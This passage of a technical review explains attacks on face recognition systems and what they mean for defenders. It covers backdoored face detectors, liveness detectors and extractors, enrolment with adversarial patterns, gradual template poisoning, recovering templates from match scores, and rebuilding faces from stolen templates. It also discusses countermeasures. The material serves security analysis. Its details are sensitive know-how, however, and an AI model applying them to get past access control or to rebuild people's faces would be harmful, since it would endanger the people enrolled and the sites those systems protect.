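A similarity below the threshold can still reveal a forgotten person. Öztürk and colleagues call forgetting "weak" if genuine pairs score below the threshold but still differ from pairs of strangers, and "strong" if the two are indistinguishable. Only the orthonormal frame came close to strong forgetting, and only when at least one of the photographs had been used in the process. Hard dispersion also matched photographs of different forgotten people in 1.2 percent of cases, about 120 times the intended rate, so a person who asked for privacy could be mistaken for someone else who had done the same.

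Old records weaken the protection further. When the researchers averaged a forgotten person's earlier embeddings into one template, new photographs matched it 27 percent of the time with the orthonormal frame, compared with 1 percent for single photographs. With another of their methods, averaging raised the match rate from 12 to 95 percent. Making a system forget a person therefore also requires deleting the templates and linked photographs already on file.

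### Who decides whom a model forgets

Öztürk and colleagues describe forgetting as the opposite of a backdoor, because a backdoor makes a system accept a false match and forgetting makes it reject a true one. That contrast holds for merging backdoors but not for shattering backdoors, which also make a system reject true matches. Either a lawful privacy request or a secret edit would let a wanted man pass a camera without triggering an alert.

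The difference is who authorised the change and whether the system's owner knows about it. Changing the model is harder to manage than deleting a record, because the change affects every gallery that uses the model. If a supplier edited its general product so that it no longer recognised a shop's customer, and then sold the same model to the police, searches of police watchlists would also fail to find her. Automatic border gates might turn her away too, since the model could no longer match her with her passport. If the aim is only to remove her from one shop's gallery, deleting her template is simpler and does not affect other systems. Altering the model makes sense mainly when the operator could otherwise enrol her again from any new picture.

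A supplier that offers to make its model forget a person's face also has to verify each request, because a criminal could otherwise submit his own photographs under an invented name. It would have to collect a set of photographs from each applicant too, even though applicants want less of their facial data stored.

Forgetting leaves traces that an auditor can look for. Öztürk and colleagues found that it shifted the similarity scores of people who should remain recognisable, and that the shift was much larger with the orthonormal frame than with hard dispersion. Someone who knows the original model's scores could detect such a shift without knowing whom the model had forgotten. However, if the supplier routinely honours privacy requests, a dishonest employee could attribute the shift to those requests. An auditor would need a record of every approved request and a way to test that the model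 had forgotten nobody else.

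## How one backdoored component affects the whole system

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the face detector or the liveness detector, which may come from different suppliers than the extractor. These two networks process every face before the extractor does, so they can block an attack on the extractor.

### A detector that reports false faces

In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) attacked a common type of detector that checks 16,800 preset boxes in every image. For each box, the network returns 15 numbers: four adjust the box, ten locate facial landmarks, and one gives the confidence that the box contains a face. Ordinary code then discards boxes with low confidence and boxes that overlap one with higher confidence.

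To plant the first backdoor, the researchers pasted a small square of coloured noise into some of the training pictures and labelled each square as a face, with its own box and five evenly spaced landmarks. The detectors learned to report the square as a face, with a success rate of up to 99.5 percent, or 96.7 percent for a square of faint stripes. They still found real faces as well as before. Poisoning 1 percent of the training pictures was sometimes enough, but small or faint triggers needed more.

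The rest of the system then treats the square as a face. The alignment step crops it, and the extractor turns it into an embedding, as it would any input. The same pattern produces nearly the same embedding whoever holds it. If an accomplice enrols with the printed square, anyone with a copy can match that template. An all-to-one backdoor has the same effect, but here nobody has tampered with the extractor.

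In practice, the accomplice's own face will probably be in the picture as well. The attack could then fail if the product uses only the largest face or rejects pictures with two, or if a clerk looks at the enrolment picture.

### A detector that misplaces the eyes and mouth

The second backdoor changes where the detector places the facial landmarks, but not the box around the face. Le Roux and colleagues put a trigger on real faces in the training pictures and rotated the recorded positions of the eyes, nose and mouth by 30 degrees. They counted an attack as successful when the detector placed the landmarks closer to the false positions than to the true ones. By this measure, the attack succeeded up to 99.6 percent of the time with a blue square as the trigger and up to 99.4 percent with faint stripes.

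This backdoor is harder to plant. With 1 percent of the pictures poisoned, it failed in every setting except one, where it worked 58.1 percent of the time. Another detector, trained to swap the left eye with the left corner of the mouth, did so 78.1 percent of the time.

Alignment uses the landmarks to rotate a face upright, so false landmarks make it tilt a face that was already straight. In tests of complete systems, misaligned faces of different people often matched each other. The extractor was trained only on properly aligned faces, so it has probably never learned to tell people apart in crooked ones, and many of their embeddings end up in the same region of the sphere.

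Le Roux and colleagues recommend running a second, independently trained detector and comparing its boxes and landmarks with those of the first. This could expose both backdoors, since a second supplier's network is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. They also suggest simple geometric rules, such as requiring the eyes to be above the nose. That rule would catch the swapped eye and mouth, but it could miss a 30-degree rotation, which can leave the eyes above the nose. Honest users also tilt their heads. They did not measure how well either check works.

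### A liveness detector that passes marked fakes

The poisoning methods developed for face classifiers also work on liveness detectors. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, added triggers to pictures of fakes and changed their labels to "live", with a poison rate of 10 percent. They used two network designs and four triggers: a small square, a pair of glasses, stripes, and a patch optimised to activate one neuron. Tested on its own, each backdoored network accepted at least 99.9 percent of fakes carrying its trigger. Most remained about as accurate as before on other pictures. The exception was one design with the glasses trigger, whose accuracy fell from 94.6 to 84.3 percent, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

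*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes a less visible attack, in which the attacker chooses one fake, such as a particular photograph shown on a screen, and uses a separate network to hide its features in pictures of live faces. These pictures look only slightly different around the eyes and mouth, and their "live" labels are correct. A liveness detector trained on data that includes them is meant to accept the chosen fake but still reject others.

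The results depend heavily on the detector and the data. On one public dataset, the chosen fake always passed one detector at a poison rate of 50 percent and another at 60 percent. On a second dataset, it passed at most 43 percent of the time, at a poison rate of 80 percent. In the test with a 50 percent poison rate, the average error rose from 12.7 to 19.1 percent, although the paper describes the loss of ordinary accuracy as slight. Only someone who supplies most of the training data, such as a contractor, could poison half of it. The natural look of the pictures would then help the attacker, because a customer might inspect a sample.

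A backdoored liveness detector can remove the need for an accomplice. Suppose an attacker prints a photograph of the director and adds the trigger. The liveness detector accepts the print as live, and the extractor correctly produces features that match the template from the director's normal enrollment. The attacker needs only her picture and a trigger that doesn't hide too much of her face.

### Twenty systems and fifteen attacks

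Le Roux and colleagues tested whether backdoors still work in a complete system by combining two detector designs, two liveness detectors and five extractors into 20 configurations. They tried 15 attacks, each with at most one compromised network. Most used a backdoor in one of the three networks, including the extractor backdoors that the same team had trained on poisoned photographs, and one used no backdoor.

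The test set had 2,048 pictures of live faces and 2,048 of fakes, covering 256 people. The researchers used the fakes to test backdoors in the liveness detector and the live faces for everything else. They added the triggers digitally to the original pictures, so each trigger had to survive detection and alignment.

They summarise each attack in a survival rate, the share of attempts that pass every stage:

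survival rate = *D* × *L* × *M*.

Here *D* is the detector's average precision on the triggered faces, *L* is the share of those faces that the liveness detector passes, and *M* is the share of pairs that the extractor matches when two different people both carry the trigger. Average precision also accounts for false detections, so it isn't strictly a probability, but treating *D* as one makes little difference because it was above 96 percent for all the attacks below.

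The table gives averages over the configurations. The extractor backdoors in it are those trained with changed labels.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Pass the liveness detector | Pairs that match | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, false face | Square | 20.4% | 95.3% | 19.4% |
| Detector, false face | Stripes | 76.7% | 98.6% | 74.8% |
| Detector, moved landmarks | Square | 17.7% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
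| Detector, moved landmarks | Stripes | 49.4% | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Liveness detector | Square | 57.2% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Liveness detector | Optimised patch | 14.5% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Liveness detector | Glasses | 77.4% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Liveness detector | Stripes | 94.1% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Extractor | Square | 20.3% | 97.6% | 19.7% |
| Extractor | Mask-shaped patch | 22.3% | 98.6% | 21.7% |
| Extractor | Stripes | 76.1% | 87.4% | 64.1% |

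The extractor makes the identity decision, but the detector was usually the better target. Detector backdoors triggered by stripes had the highest survival rate in 16 of the 20 configurations. However, the stripes cover the whole face, and Le Roux and colleagues consider them hardly usable in real life. Among the triggers that a person could wear or hold, glasses had the highest survival rates, from about 15 to 68 percent depending on the configuration.

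Several backdoors that worked almost perfectly in isolation became much weaker in a complete system. At the liveness detector, the optimised patch's success rate fell from 100 percent to 14.5 percent, about the rate at which these networks passed fakes with no trigger. The researchers suspect that alignment destroyed the patch's fine pattern when it rotated and rescaled the face. Stripe triggers for the extractor also weakened. On one extractor design, they matched every pair of faces that were already aligned, but only about half of the pairs in the complete system.

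One backdoored extractor had normal accuracy on the standard test sets but matched almost every pair of faces once it was part of a system, with or without the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues think the plain grey areas that alignment leaves at the edges of a picture may have activated the backdoor. A door using this extractor would open for almost anyone who passed the liveness check, so its owner would soon notice the fault. But a buyer who tested the extractor only on already aligned faces might not find the fault before installation.

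The attack without a backdoor used the printed pattern that Chen and colleagues designed for an accomplice to wear at enrolment. Its average survival rate on unmodified networks was 24.3 percent, slightly higher than the square or the mask-shaped patch achieved with a backdoored extractor.

### What the survival rate leaves out

Two of the tested systems show how the formula works. They use the same detector design, the same liveness detector and the same extractor design. In the first, the detector has a landmark backdoor with stripes as the trigger. Its survival rate is

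0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 93.4 percent.

In the second, the extractor has a backdoor with the small square as the trigger:

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 19.8 percent.

The extractor backdoor matches about 98 percent of the pairs that reach it. The attack fails mostly because the liveness detector rejects four in five faces with the square.

However, the formula counts the detector and the liveness detector only once, although a match involves two faces, the accomplice's at enrolment and the intruder's later. If the system checks liveness on both occasions, both faces have to pass. With one independent try each, the chance of success is

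(*D* × *L*)² × *M*.

If the system also checks liveness at enrolment, the square's survival rate is (0.990 × 0.205)² × 0.978, or about 4 percent instead of 19.8. The landmark attack's rate falls only from 93.4 to about 89 percent, because nearly all of its faces pass each time. The printed survival rates therefore apply to a system that accepts an uploaded enrolment picture without a liveness check. They overstate how well the weaker attacks work on a system that checks at enrolment too.

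Retries can raise the attack's chance of success. An accomplice who registers at home may be able to keep trying until the system accepts the picture. If each try has a 20 percent chance and the tries are independent, ten tries give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success, and the intruder's chance at the door is then close to the reported 19.8 percent per try. But the tries may be far from independent, because a liveness detector that rejects a certain patch on a certain face may well reject the same combination a minute later.

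The survival rate also understates the risk from a backdoor in the liveness detector. The table gives the square a survival rate of only 2.4 percent in that position, because the extractor has no backdoor and a small square does not make two different people look alike. The 4.2 percent of pairs that match are the extractors' ordinary false matches. But an attacker with a marked photograph of the director doesn't need a false match, because the extractor would compare the director's picture with her own template. More than half of the fakes with the square reached the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues did not measure this attack, so its success rate is unknown, but it is likely to be much higher than 2.4 percent.

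The success of these attacks also depends on the extractor's match threshold. Without any trigger, the unmodified extractors in these systems wrongly matched between about 0.7 and 14 percent of pairs of different people. The threshold's effect is clearest for glasses with a backdoored liveness detector, because there the extractor matches two people only when the same glasses make them look similar enough. The strictest extractor matched about a quarter of such pairs and the loosest about four-fifths. The landmark attack with stripes depends less on the threshold. Behind one of the liveness detectors, even the strictest extractor matched about 97 percent of pairs. None of the tests came close to the threshold of a phone with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, which is thousands of times stricter.

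### How much depends on the liveness detector

The average survival rate of 36.5 percent for the landmark attack with stripes describes none of the tested systems. With one liveness detector, AENet, the rate was between 82 and 94 percent in all ten configurations. With the other, MobileNetV2, it never exceeded 2 percent. The system with a survival rate of 93.4 percent fell to 0.9 percent when the researchers changed only the liveness detector. (The average is also slightly misleading as arithmetic. It multiplies the average rates of the three stages, while averaging the 20 survival rates themselves gives about 45 percent.)

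AENet, one of the two liveness detectors, almost certainly accepted 96.0 percent of live faces without a trigger. The published tables for individual systems label this figure a false rejection rate, but another version of the tables calls it an acceptance rate. In their detector study, Le Roux and colleagues also report a false rejection rate of only 4.0 percent for what appears to be the same set-up.

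The mistake doesn't change the survival rates, which use only the figures for triggered faces, but the corrected figure helps to explain them. The people in the two worked examples are real and alive, and AENet passed 96 percent of their faces without a trigger, 97.6 percent with stripes and moved landmarks, and 20.5 percent with a small square. So the stripes and moved landmarks did not make AENet more likely to reject a face. It probably rejected most faces with the square because a patch pasted in by software resembles the traces of a fake, not because it recognised an intruder.

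MobileNetV2 accepted only about 85 percent of ordinary live faces, so it would annoy many honest users. It was much stricter than AENet only with misaligned faces. It passed faces with the square, or with stripes and correct landmarks, about as often as AENet did, so general strictness does not explain why it stopped the landmark attack. The study does not explain why the networks differed on misaligned faces, and a buyer could not have predicted this from their ordinary accuracy, which was 95.3 percent for AENet and 94.6 percent for MobileNetV2.

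Both liveness detectors are off-the-shelf networks with two classes, which Le Roux and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. A commercial liveness detector that uses a depth camera or several video frames might stop more of the triggers, but it would not help if the detector itself contained the backdoor.

### Adding an image-quality check

Many products also check image quality, and this check might be expected to reject a face with a coloured square on it. Le Roux and colleagues added a ready-made quality network between the detector and AENet and tested three extractor backdoors.

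| Trigger | Pass the quality check | Pass the liveness detector | Pairs that match | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 90.3% | 59.4% | 96.6% | 51.3% |
| Mask-shaped patch | 79.1% | 59.7% | 96.8% | 45.1% |
| Stripes | 70.2% | 90.4% | 49.8% | 29.8% |

The quality check stopped only 10 to 30 percent of the triggered faces. Such networks estimate how useful a picture will be for recognition, so a sharp, well-lit face with a small square on it can still score well.

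More than half of the faces with the square passed both the quality check and the liveness detector in this test, compared with 19.8 percent that passed the liveness detector alone in the earlier one. Adding a check cannot increase the number of faces that get through if everything else stays the same, so the pictures or the set-up must have differed. The two sets of survival rates are therefore not comparable.

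Le Roux and colleagues call the quality test preliminary. They add that some of their attacks meet the passport photograph rules set by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization. A human official might still question the square.

### Printed triggers and a sticky note

Software added the triggers in all of these system tests, so Le Roux and colleagues also tried real objects in front of a webcam. The false-face trigger was more dependable than the landmark trigger. In the detector study, a pattern printed on plain white paper produced a false face whenever it was in view, while the landmarks flickered between their true and false positions, so a system that takes a single picture might capture either position.

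The researchers chose a beige sticky note as the trigger for the extractor. They photographed a hand-held note 20 times, at different angles and in different light, and used the pictures to plant an all-to-one backdoor. The backdoor worked every time in digital tests, and the extractor stayed about as accurate as comparable models on ordinary faces. They then built a complete system around the extractor, with AENet as the liveness detector, and collected pictures of ten volunteers in nine sessions over two days.

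When both pictures in a pair came from the same day, up to 70 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with a survival rate of about 20 percent for the digital square. One possible reason is that the liveness detector is less likely to flag a real note in the same light as the face than a pasted square. However, the test used just over 50 pairs. Even if all the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, and they were not independent, because the same ten people appeared repeatedly.

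When the two pictures came from different days, the success rate dropped to about 20 percent, which the researchers attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting. This lower rate is more relevant to controlling entry through a door, because an accomplice enrols once and the intruder comes days or months later. An attacker could try to reproduce the original lighting or enrol the accomplice again shortly before the break-in, but both require more access to the site.

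The note also had to stay clearly visible. The backdoor stopped working when a hand covered two or more of the note's sides, when someone crossed the note out or drew a large circle on it, or when squeezing it made the light fall on it unevenly. Small dots did not stop the backdoor, nor did writing in red, probably because one of the notes in the training pictures had a word written on it. An attacker who anticipates such problems can add examples of them to the training pictures, but the researchers did not test whether training pictures taken in many kinds of light would make the backdoor work from one day to the next.

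## Attacks through enrolment, stored templates and match scores

The sticky note worked because the researchers had tampered with the extractor. No tampering is needed if an accomplice enrols wearing a pattern that affects an unmodified extractor's output more than her face does. Other attackers need no accomplice, because they exploit the way a system updates its templates, the match scores it returns or a leaked copy of its database.

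### Enrolling in a pattern that others can wear

Chen and colleagues call the version that uses an accomplice the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA). Anyone who later wears the same pattern matches the accomplice's template, as with an all-to-one backdoor.

FIBA works because the extractor relies mostly on the eyes and nose to tell people apart. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people and covered the same area in both. Covering the mouth or cheeks had little effect on how similar the two embeddings were, but covering the eyes and nose made them much more similar. The FIBA pattern therefore covers the area around the eyes, and a program adjusts it until many different faces wearing it produce nearly the same embedding. The program needs about 50 faces from a public collection, and none of them has to belong to a future intruder.

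This is an advantage over face morphing and an earlier enrolment attack that Chen and colleagues cite, which also needed the intruders' photographs. The earlier attack's success rate fell to nearly zero with ten intruders.

In digital tests, the researchers designed patterns on one public extractor and tried them on five others. At a similarity threshold of 0.35, patterns designed with high-quality photographs made 92 to almost 100 percent of pairs match. With poorer photographs, the rate fell to as low as 52 percent. The accomplice had to wear the pattern at enrolment. When the accomplice enrolled with a bare face and only the intruder wore a pattern, the success rate in one test fell from 97.8 to 0.2 percent.

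The researchers then tested five commercial face services. In the physical test, five volunteers enrolled while wearing printed patterns, and five others tried to match each of them.

| Service | Digital pattern | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 2 of 25 |

All five vendors claim a false match rate (FMR) below 0.1 percent, which may still be far higher than a phone's. The large differences between the vendors suggest that a buyer can't assume one product's result applies to another.

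These services only compared pictures, so the researchers also tried three door terminals with built-in liveness checks. Each intruder could adjust the pattern up to three times. The attack succeeded for 5, 13 and 25 of the 25 pairs on the three terminals (the paper gives 13 of 25 as 42 percent, but it is 52 percent). Le Roux and colleagues' average of 24.3 percent for this attack in complete systems is near the bottom of this 20 to 100 percent range. When the intruders also wore ordinary face masks, which the terminals are said to support, all 25 pairs matched on all three terminals. The mask hid the rest of the face, leaving little to compare except the pattern. The published results include no test of masks without the pattern, so we can't tell how many of these matches the masks alone would have caused.

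A liveness check is a weak defence here because the person wearing the pattern is alive. Supervised enrolment works better, but it takes staff time and rules out registering from home, so many operators do without it. Most users in Chen and colleagues' survey had enrolled without supervision. An operator could instead have someone review uploaded pictures afterwards, or use software that looks for patches. Asking people to remove face masks at the door would also help, but would be less convenient.

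A second factor such as a PIN is less useful than it seems, because an accomplice who sells the pattern can also sell her PIN. Changing the model has not worked so far either. Chen and colleagues retrained one extractor to separate faces that carried the same disturbance. The attack weakened at first, but the extractor then lost its ordinary accuracy and the triggered faces became similar again.

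### Moving a template a little at a time

Some systems update a person's template after enrolment because faces change with age, facial hair and glasses. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic) reports that Apple's Face ID could add a new picture after a successful unlock, or after a failed attempt if the user promptly entered the correct passcode. Windows Hello, Microsoft's equivalent for computers, required a PIN or password before updating.

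Automatic updating lets an attacker change a stored template without direct access to it. Suppose an embedding were a single number. The owner's ten enrolment pictures all lie at 0, and the attacker's face lies at 6.5. The system accepts any picture within 4 of the average of its stored pictures, then stores that picture as well. It rejects the attacker's bare face, so he wears a disguise that moves him to 4. The new average is 4/11 ≈ 0.36, and the limit moves to 4.36. A second disguise at 4.36 raises the average to 0.70. After ten disguised pictures, each at the current limit, the average is about 2.68 and the limit about 6.68, so the system accepts the attacker's bare face. It still accepts the owner, whose face at 0 is within 4 of the new average, so the owner notices nothing.

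Other systems compare a new picture with the nearest stored one instead of the average. In that case, the first disguised picture at 4 extends the limit to 8, and the attacker needs no others.

In Lovisotto and colleagues' experiment, the disguise was coloured glasses with a new design for each step. The simulated attacker had one photograph of the victim and knew the extractor. The researchers tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three extractors. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the range across the extractors, and the attempts include rejected ones.

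| How the system compares | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With an average that favours recent pictures | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| With the nearest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The victims' own rejection rate hardly changed, so they would have had little reason to enrol again.

When the attacker had to design the glasses using a different extractor from the system's, about 15 percent of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. Most of the others failed because the system never accepted the disguise. The thresholds were loose, with false match rates between 0.9 and 3 percent, which is roughly ten thousand or more times a phone's rate. The researchers used software to add the glasses to existing photographs and did not test a liveness check.

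A disguised picture can change the template only if the system first accepts it as the owner, so an attacker who can do this can already unlock the device. Changing the template lets the attacker unlock it later without the glasses. This would be more useful to someone who can pick up the victim's phone repeatedly, such as a partner or colleague, than to a thief who has it once.

Lovisotto and colleagues propose a detector that compares the directions of successive template updates. An attacker's pictures keep moving the template towards his face, while the owner's pictures usually move it in varying directions. The detector caught more than 99 percent of attacks by the second attempt. At that setting it also flagged 5 to 8 percent of genuine updates, and 11 to 15 percent when the owner was wearing glasses, since glasses also shift embeddings in a consistent direction. It would therefore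 sometimes refuse an update when the owner's appearance had changed. Because it needs two updates to compare, it can't stop an attacker who succeeds with one, as 38 to 61 percent of attackers did against systems that used the nearest picture.

A simpler way to limit the attack is to ask for the PIN before every template update. This stops anyone who doesn't know the PIN, but users have to enter it more often. A system that never updates its templates avoids the attack entirely, but it will reject its users more often as they age.

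### What a similarity score reveals

An attacker who has never seen the victim can also work out the victim's template if the system reports how similar his pictures are to it. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 512. The attacker submits a face with the embedding (1, 0) and gets a similarity of 0.6. The template must then be (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8), the only two vectors of length one whose cosine similarity with (1, 0) is 0.6. He then submits a face with the embedding (0, 1) and gets 0.8, so the template is (0.6, 0.8).

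In principle, 512 independent match scores are enough to recover a template of 512 numbers. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) recovered the templates of 300 people this way, each closely enough to match and with at most 513 attempts. Their simulated attacker could submit any embedding. An attacker who can submit only pictures has a harder task. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) was the first to recover recognisable faces from the scores of an open-set system without any knowledge of the model or its embeddings. It took 50,000 queries, by Kim and colleagues' count.

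Kim and colleagues needed only 100 queries per victim, because faces are not spread evenly over the sphere and some directions are much more informative about a face than others. In one of their tests, estimates limited to the 100 most informative directions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true templates, and more than 97 percent of them passed a threshold set for an FMR of one in a million. That test assumed perfect scores. A real attacker doesn't have the target's extractor and uses a public one instead, which works because well-trained extractors arrange the same faces in similar ways. Another network then turns the estimated template into a face image.

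The main test was on Amazon Rekognition, a cloud service that returns a confidence score between 0 and 100. At a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the attack succeeded for 92.8 percent of people in a standard dataset, and for 95.2 and 96.9 percent in two others. When Kim and colleagues repeated an earlier method with the same number of queries, it succeeded for 0.33 percent of people in the first dataset. On three open models at an FMR of one in a million, the new attack succeeded in 32.63 to 89.27 percent of cases. The lowest rate was for the extractor that differed most from the stand-in.

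A strict threshold therefore protects much less against an attacker who can see scores than against a stranger who looks similar by chance. The figure of 100 queries slightly understates the attacker's work, because it leaves out a preparation step that uses scores for 4,950 pairs of the attacker's own reference faces. The attacker can reuse the results of that step against every later victim.

Kim and colleagues submitted the pictures directly to the service, with no camera and no liveness check. The rebuilt faces were small (128 by 128 pixels) and often looked unlike the victim to people, even when they scored higher than a second genuine photograph. With a generator that produces larger pictures, the success rate at threshold 99 fell to 54 percent. The attack is therefore most worrying for remote checks in which the attacker controls the camera signal and nobody looks at the picture.

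### Hiding the scores

The obvious remedy is to return less information. The mildest version is to round the scores, but *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) found that rounding did not stop an attack that gradually improves a set of candidate faces. A service can go further and answer only yes or no, but its customers then cannot set their own threshold or send borderline cases to a person. Kim and colleagues add that developers and other insiders may still see the raw scores.

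Even yes-or-no answers reveal something. The system says yes to every embedding within a certain distance of the template, so the accepted embeddings fill a ball with the template at its centre. Three points on the edge of a circle are enough to calculate its centre, and in 512 dimensions 513 points are enough. Rahimi and colleagues needed 20 attempts to locate each point accurately, plus some to find a first embedding that the system accepted. At an FMR of 0.1 percent, finding the first one takes 1,000 attempts on average, for a total of

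1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260.

Faces rebuilt from these templates matched the original photographs at least 99 percent of the time. In the hardest test, with a different photograph and a different extractor, they matched 34 to 80 percent of the time.

This attack is much easier to block than the one that uses scores. At an FMR of one in a million, finding the first accepted embedding would take about a million attempts, so a phone that asks for the passcode after five failures would stop the attack almost at once. The attacker must also control the sensor or the software behind it to submit embeddings directly to the matcher, which would bypass any liveness check on the camera image.

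Limiting queries therefore works well alongside hiding match scores but poorly as a replacement for it, because 100 queries could pass for normal use on a busy service. The provider also has to count attempts against each enrolled person as well as those from each customer, or an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. However, these limits lock out honest users after a run of bad pictures, and anyone who knows how they work can lock a victim out on purpose.

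Another option is to change the extractor so that a public one is a poor stand-in for it. Kim and colleagues tried two such designs at an FMR of one in a million. One, which spreads faces more evenly over the sphere, reduced the attack's success rate to 41.33 percent, about half the rate on comparable models. The other reduced it to 0.13 percent. Both tests used the same stand-in, so an attacker who trained one to resemble the new design might do better. Changing the extractor also requires computing a new template for everyone already enrolled.

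### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

An attacker with a leaked template database can turn the templates into pictures of faces. This attack, called template inversion, uses a second network trained on pairs of faces and their templates. Recent versions of this network convert a template into the input of a pretrained face generator, which then produces a realistic portrait. The network is trained so that the portrait's own template is close to the original.

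*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) measured success in two ways that later studies also use. The easier test compares the rebuilt face with the photograph used to create the stolen template, which roughly corresponds to an attack on the system the template was stolen from. The harder test compares it with a different photograph of the same person, as when the attacker tries the face on another system where the victim is enrolled.

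In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used both tests at an FMR of 0.1 percent. They trained their method on templates from five extractors and also tried it on templates from other extractors.

| Source of the template | Matches the same photograph | Matches another photograph |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace or FaceNet, used in training | 99% | 57% |
| Three other extractors used in training | 88–96% | 41–49% |
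| Six extractors not used in training | 25–37% | 15–17% |

The last row is the new result. Four earlier methods, each trained on a single extractor, matched the same photograph only about 0.1 percent of the time on unfamiliar extractors, which is no better than chance. A thief who doesn't know which product made the templates could do little with them until recently, but can now expect to rebuild a usable face for perhaps one victim in three or four. That is enough to be useful if he has stolen thousands of templates. An attacker who knows the product would do better with a method built for it. On ArcFace templates, the specialised methods matched other photographs in 63 to 98 percent of cases.

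All of these comparisons used digital pictures, without a camera or a liveness check. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that the attacker can inject the rebuilt picture into the target system. An attacker who cannot do this has to print the picture or show it on a screen, and the liveness detector may reject it.

*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) found that the more accurate extractors were more vulnerable to inversion, and that the rebuilt faces also worked on other recognition systems. The first result makes sense, since a template that captures a person's identity well gives the attacker more information for rebuilding the face.

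Templates that don't need to identify anyone are safer. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose image networks, which companies use to find copied or manipulated pictures, and could not rebuild faces from the embeddings these networks produced. A bank that only wants to know whether two applications use the same document photograph could store these embeddings instead of face templates, but it could not use them to recognise a customer. George and colleagues warn that a failed inversion does not prove privacy, because a stronger generator or more computing time might succeed.

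### Protecting a template that cannot be replaced

A leaked face template is harder to replace than a leaked password because the user's face stays the same. If the user enrols again on the same extractor, the new template will closely resemble the stolen one. The operator can switch to an extractor whose templates are incompatible with the old ones, but a face rebuilt from the stolen template may still match on the new system.

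Template protection is meant to make stored templates replaceable. Rahimi and colleagues list the three requirements in the international standard ISO/IEC 24745. Nobody should be able to recover the biometric data from the stored record (irreversibility) or tell that records in two databases belong to the same person (unlinkability). The operator should be able to cancel a leaked record and issue a different one from the same face (renewability).

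A simple example is to apply the same secret rotation to every template on the sphere. This leaves the angles between templates unchanged, so matching still works if the system rotates each new embedding the same way. After a leak, the operator picks a new rotation, and the stolen records no longer match. But a thief who also steals the secret can undo the rotation and rebuild the faces, so the operator must store the secret separately from the templates.

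Homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted numbers, offers stronger protection because the matcher can compare two templates without decrypting either. It is slow, although newer schemes are faster. In one of the systems that Rahimi and colleagues attacked, each attempt took about 0.9 seconds on a desktop processor. At that speed, searching a million templates one at a time would take more than ten days.

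Encryption also does not stop a system's answers from revealing information. Rahimi and colleagues attacked encrypted systems that returned scores, and the scores gave them enough information that they did not need to break the encryption. They tested the yes-or-no attack without running the full encrypted comparison, but this attack uses only the final decisions, which encrypting the templates does not hide. An operator who uses encrypted matching therefore still has to hide the scores and limit the number of attempts.

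## Attacks through the camera

To use a face rebuilt from a stolen template, an attacker must either present it to the camera or substitute it for the camera's signal. He can do the same with an ordinary photograph of the victim. He can also wear something that changes how the network scores his own face, or apply for a genuine passport with a blended photograph. All of these methods work on unmodified models.

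### Patterns designed to mislead the extractor

An adversarial accessory is an object, such as a pair of glasses or a sticker, with a pattern that a program has designed to mislead the extractor. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe the resulting picture as

*x*′ = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *p*,

where *x* is a picture of the attacker's bare face and *p* is the pattern. The mask *M* equals 1 where the accessory covers the face and 0 everywhere else. The program can change the pattern freely, but only inside the mask, since the attacker can print new glasses but not a new chin.

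Let *f* be the extractor and *v* a photograph of the victim. For impersonation, the program maximizes cos(*f*(*x*′), *f*(*v*)). For evasion, it minimizes cos(*f*(*x*′), *f*(*x*)). It starts with a random pattern, calculates which small change to each pixel would help, applies those changes and repeats. To make the pattern work outside the computer, many programs average the similarity over tilted, shifted and differently lit versions of the picture. They also penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which printers and cameras tend to blur.

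Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and two ordinary photographs of the attacker have a similarity of 0.7. He can evade recognition by moving his embedding in any direction on the sphere until the similarity has dropped by a little more than 0.3. To impersonate a stranger, he has to raise the similarity from about 0 to 0.4, which means moving the embedding in one particular direction in a 512-dimensional space.

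According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), Sharif and colleagues established this approach in 2016 with printed glasses frames. In their best-known test, a male researcher wearing the frames passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 percent of pictures. However, the researchers knew the network's weights, and the network sorted faces into fixed classes, so the result is weak evidence about an open-set product.

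An attacker who doesn't have a commercial product's weights has to design the pattern on a public extractor and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also misleads the product. Designing the pattern on several public extractors at once makes transfer more likely, because a pattern that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

### Tests on real faces

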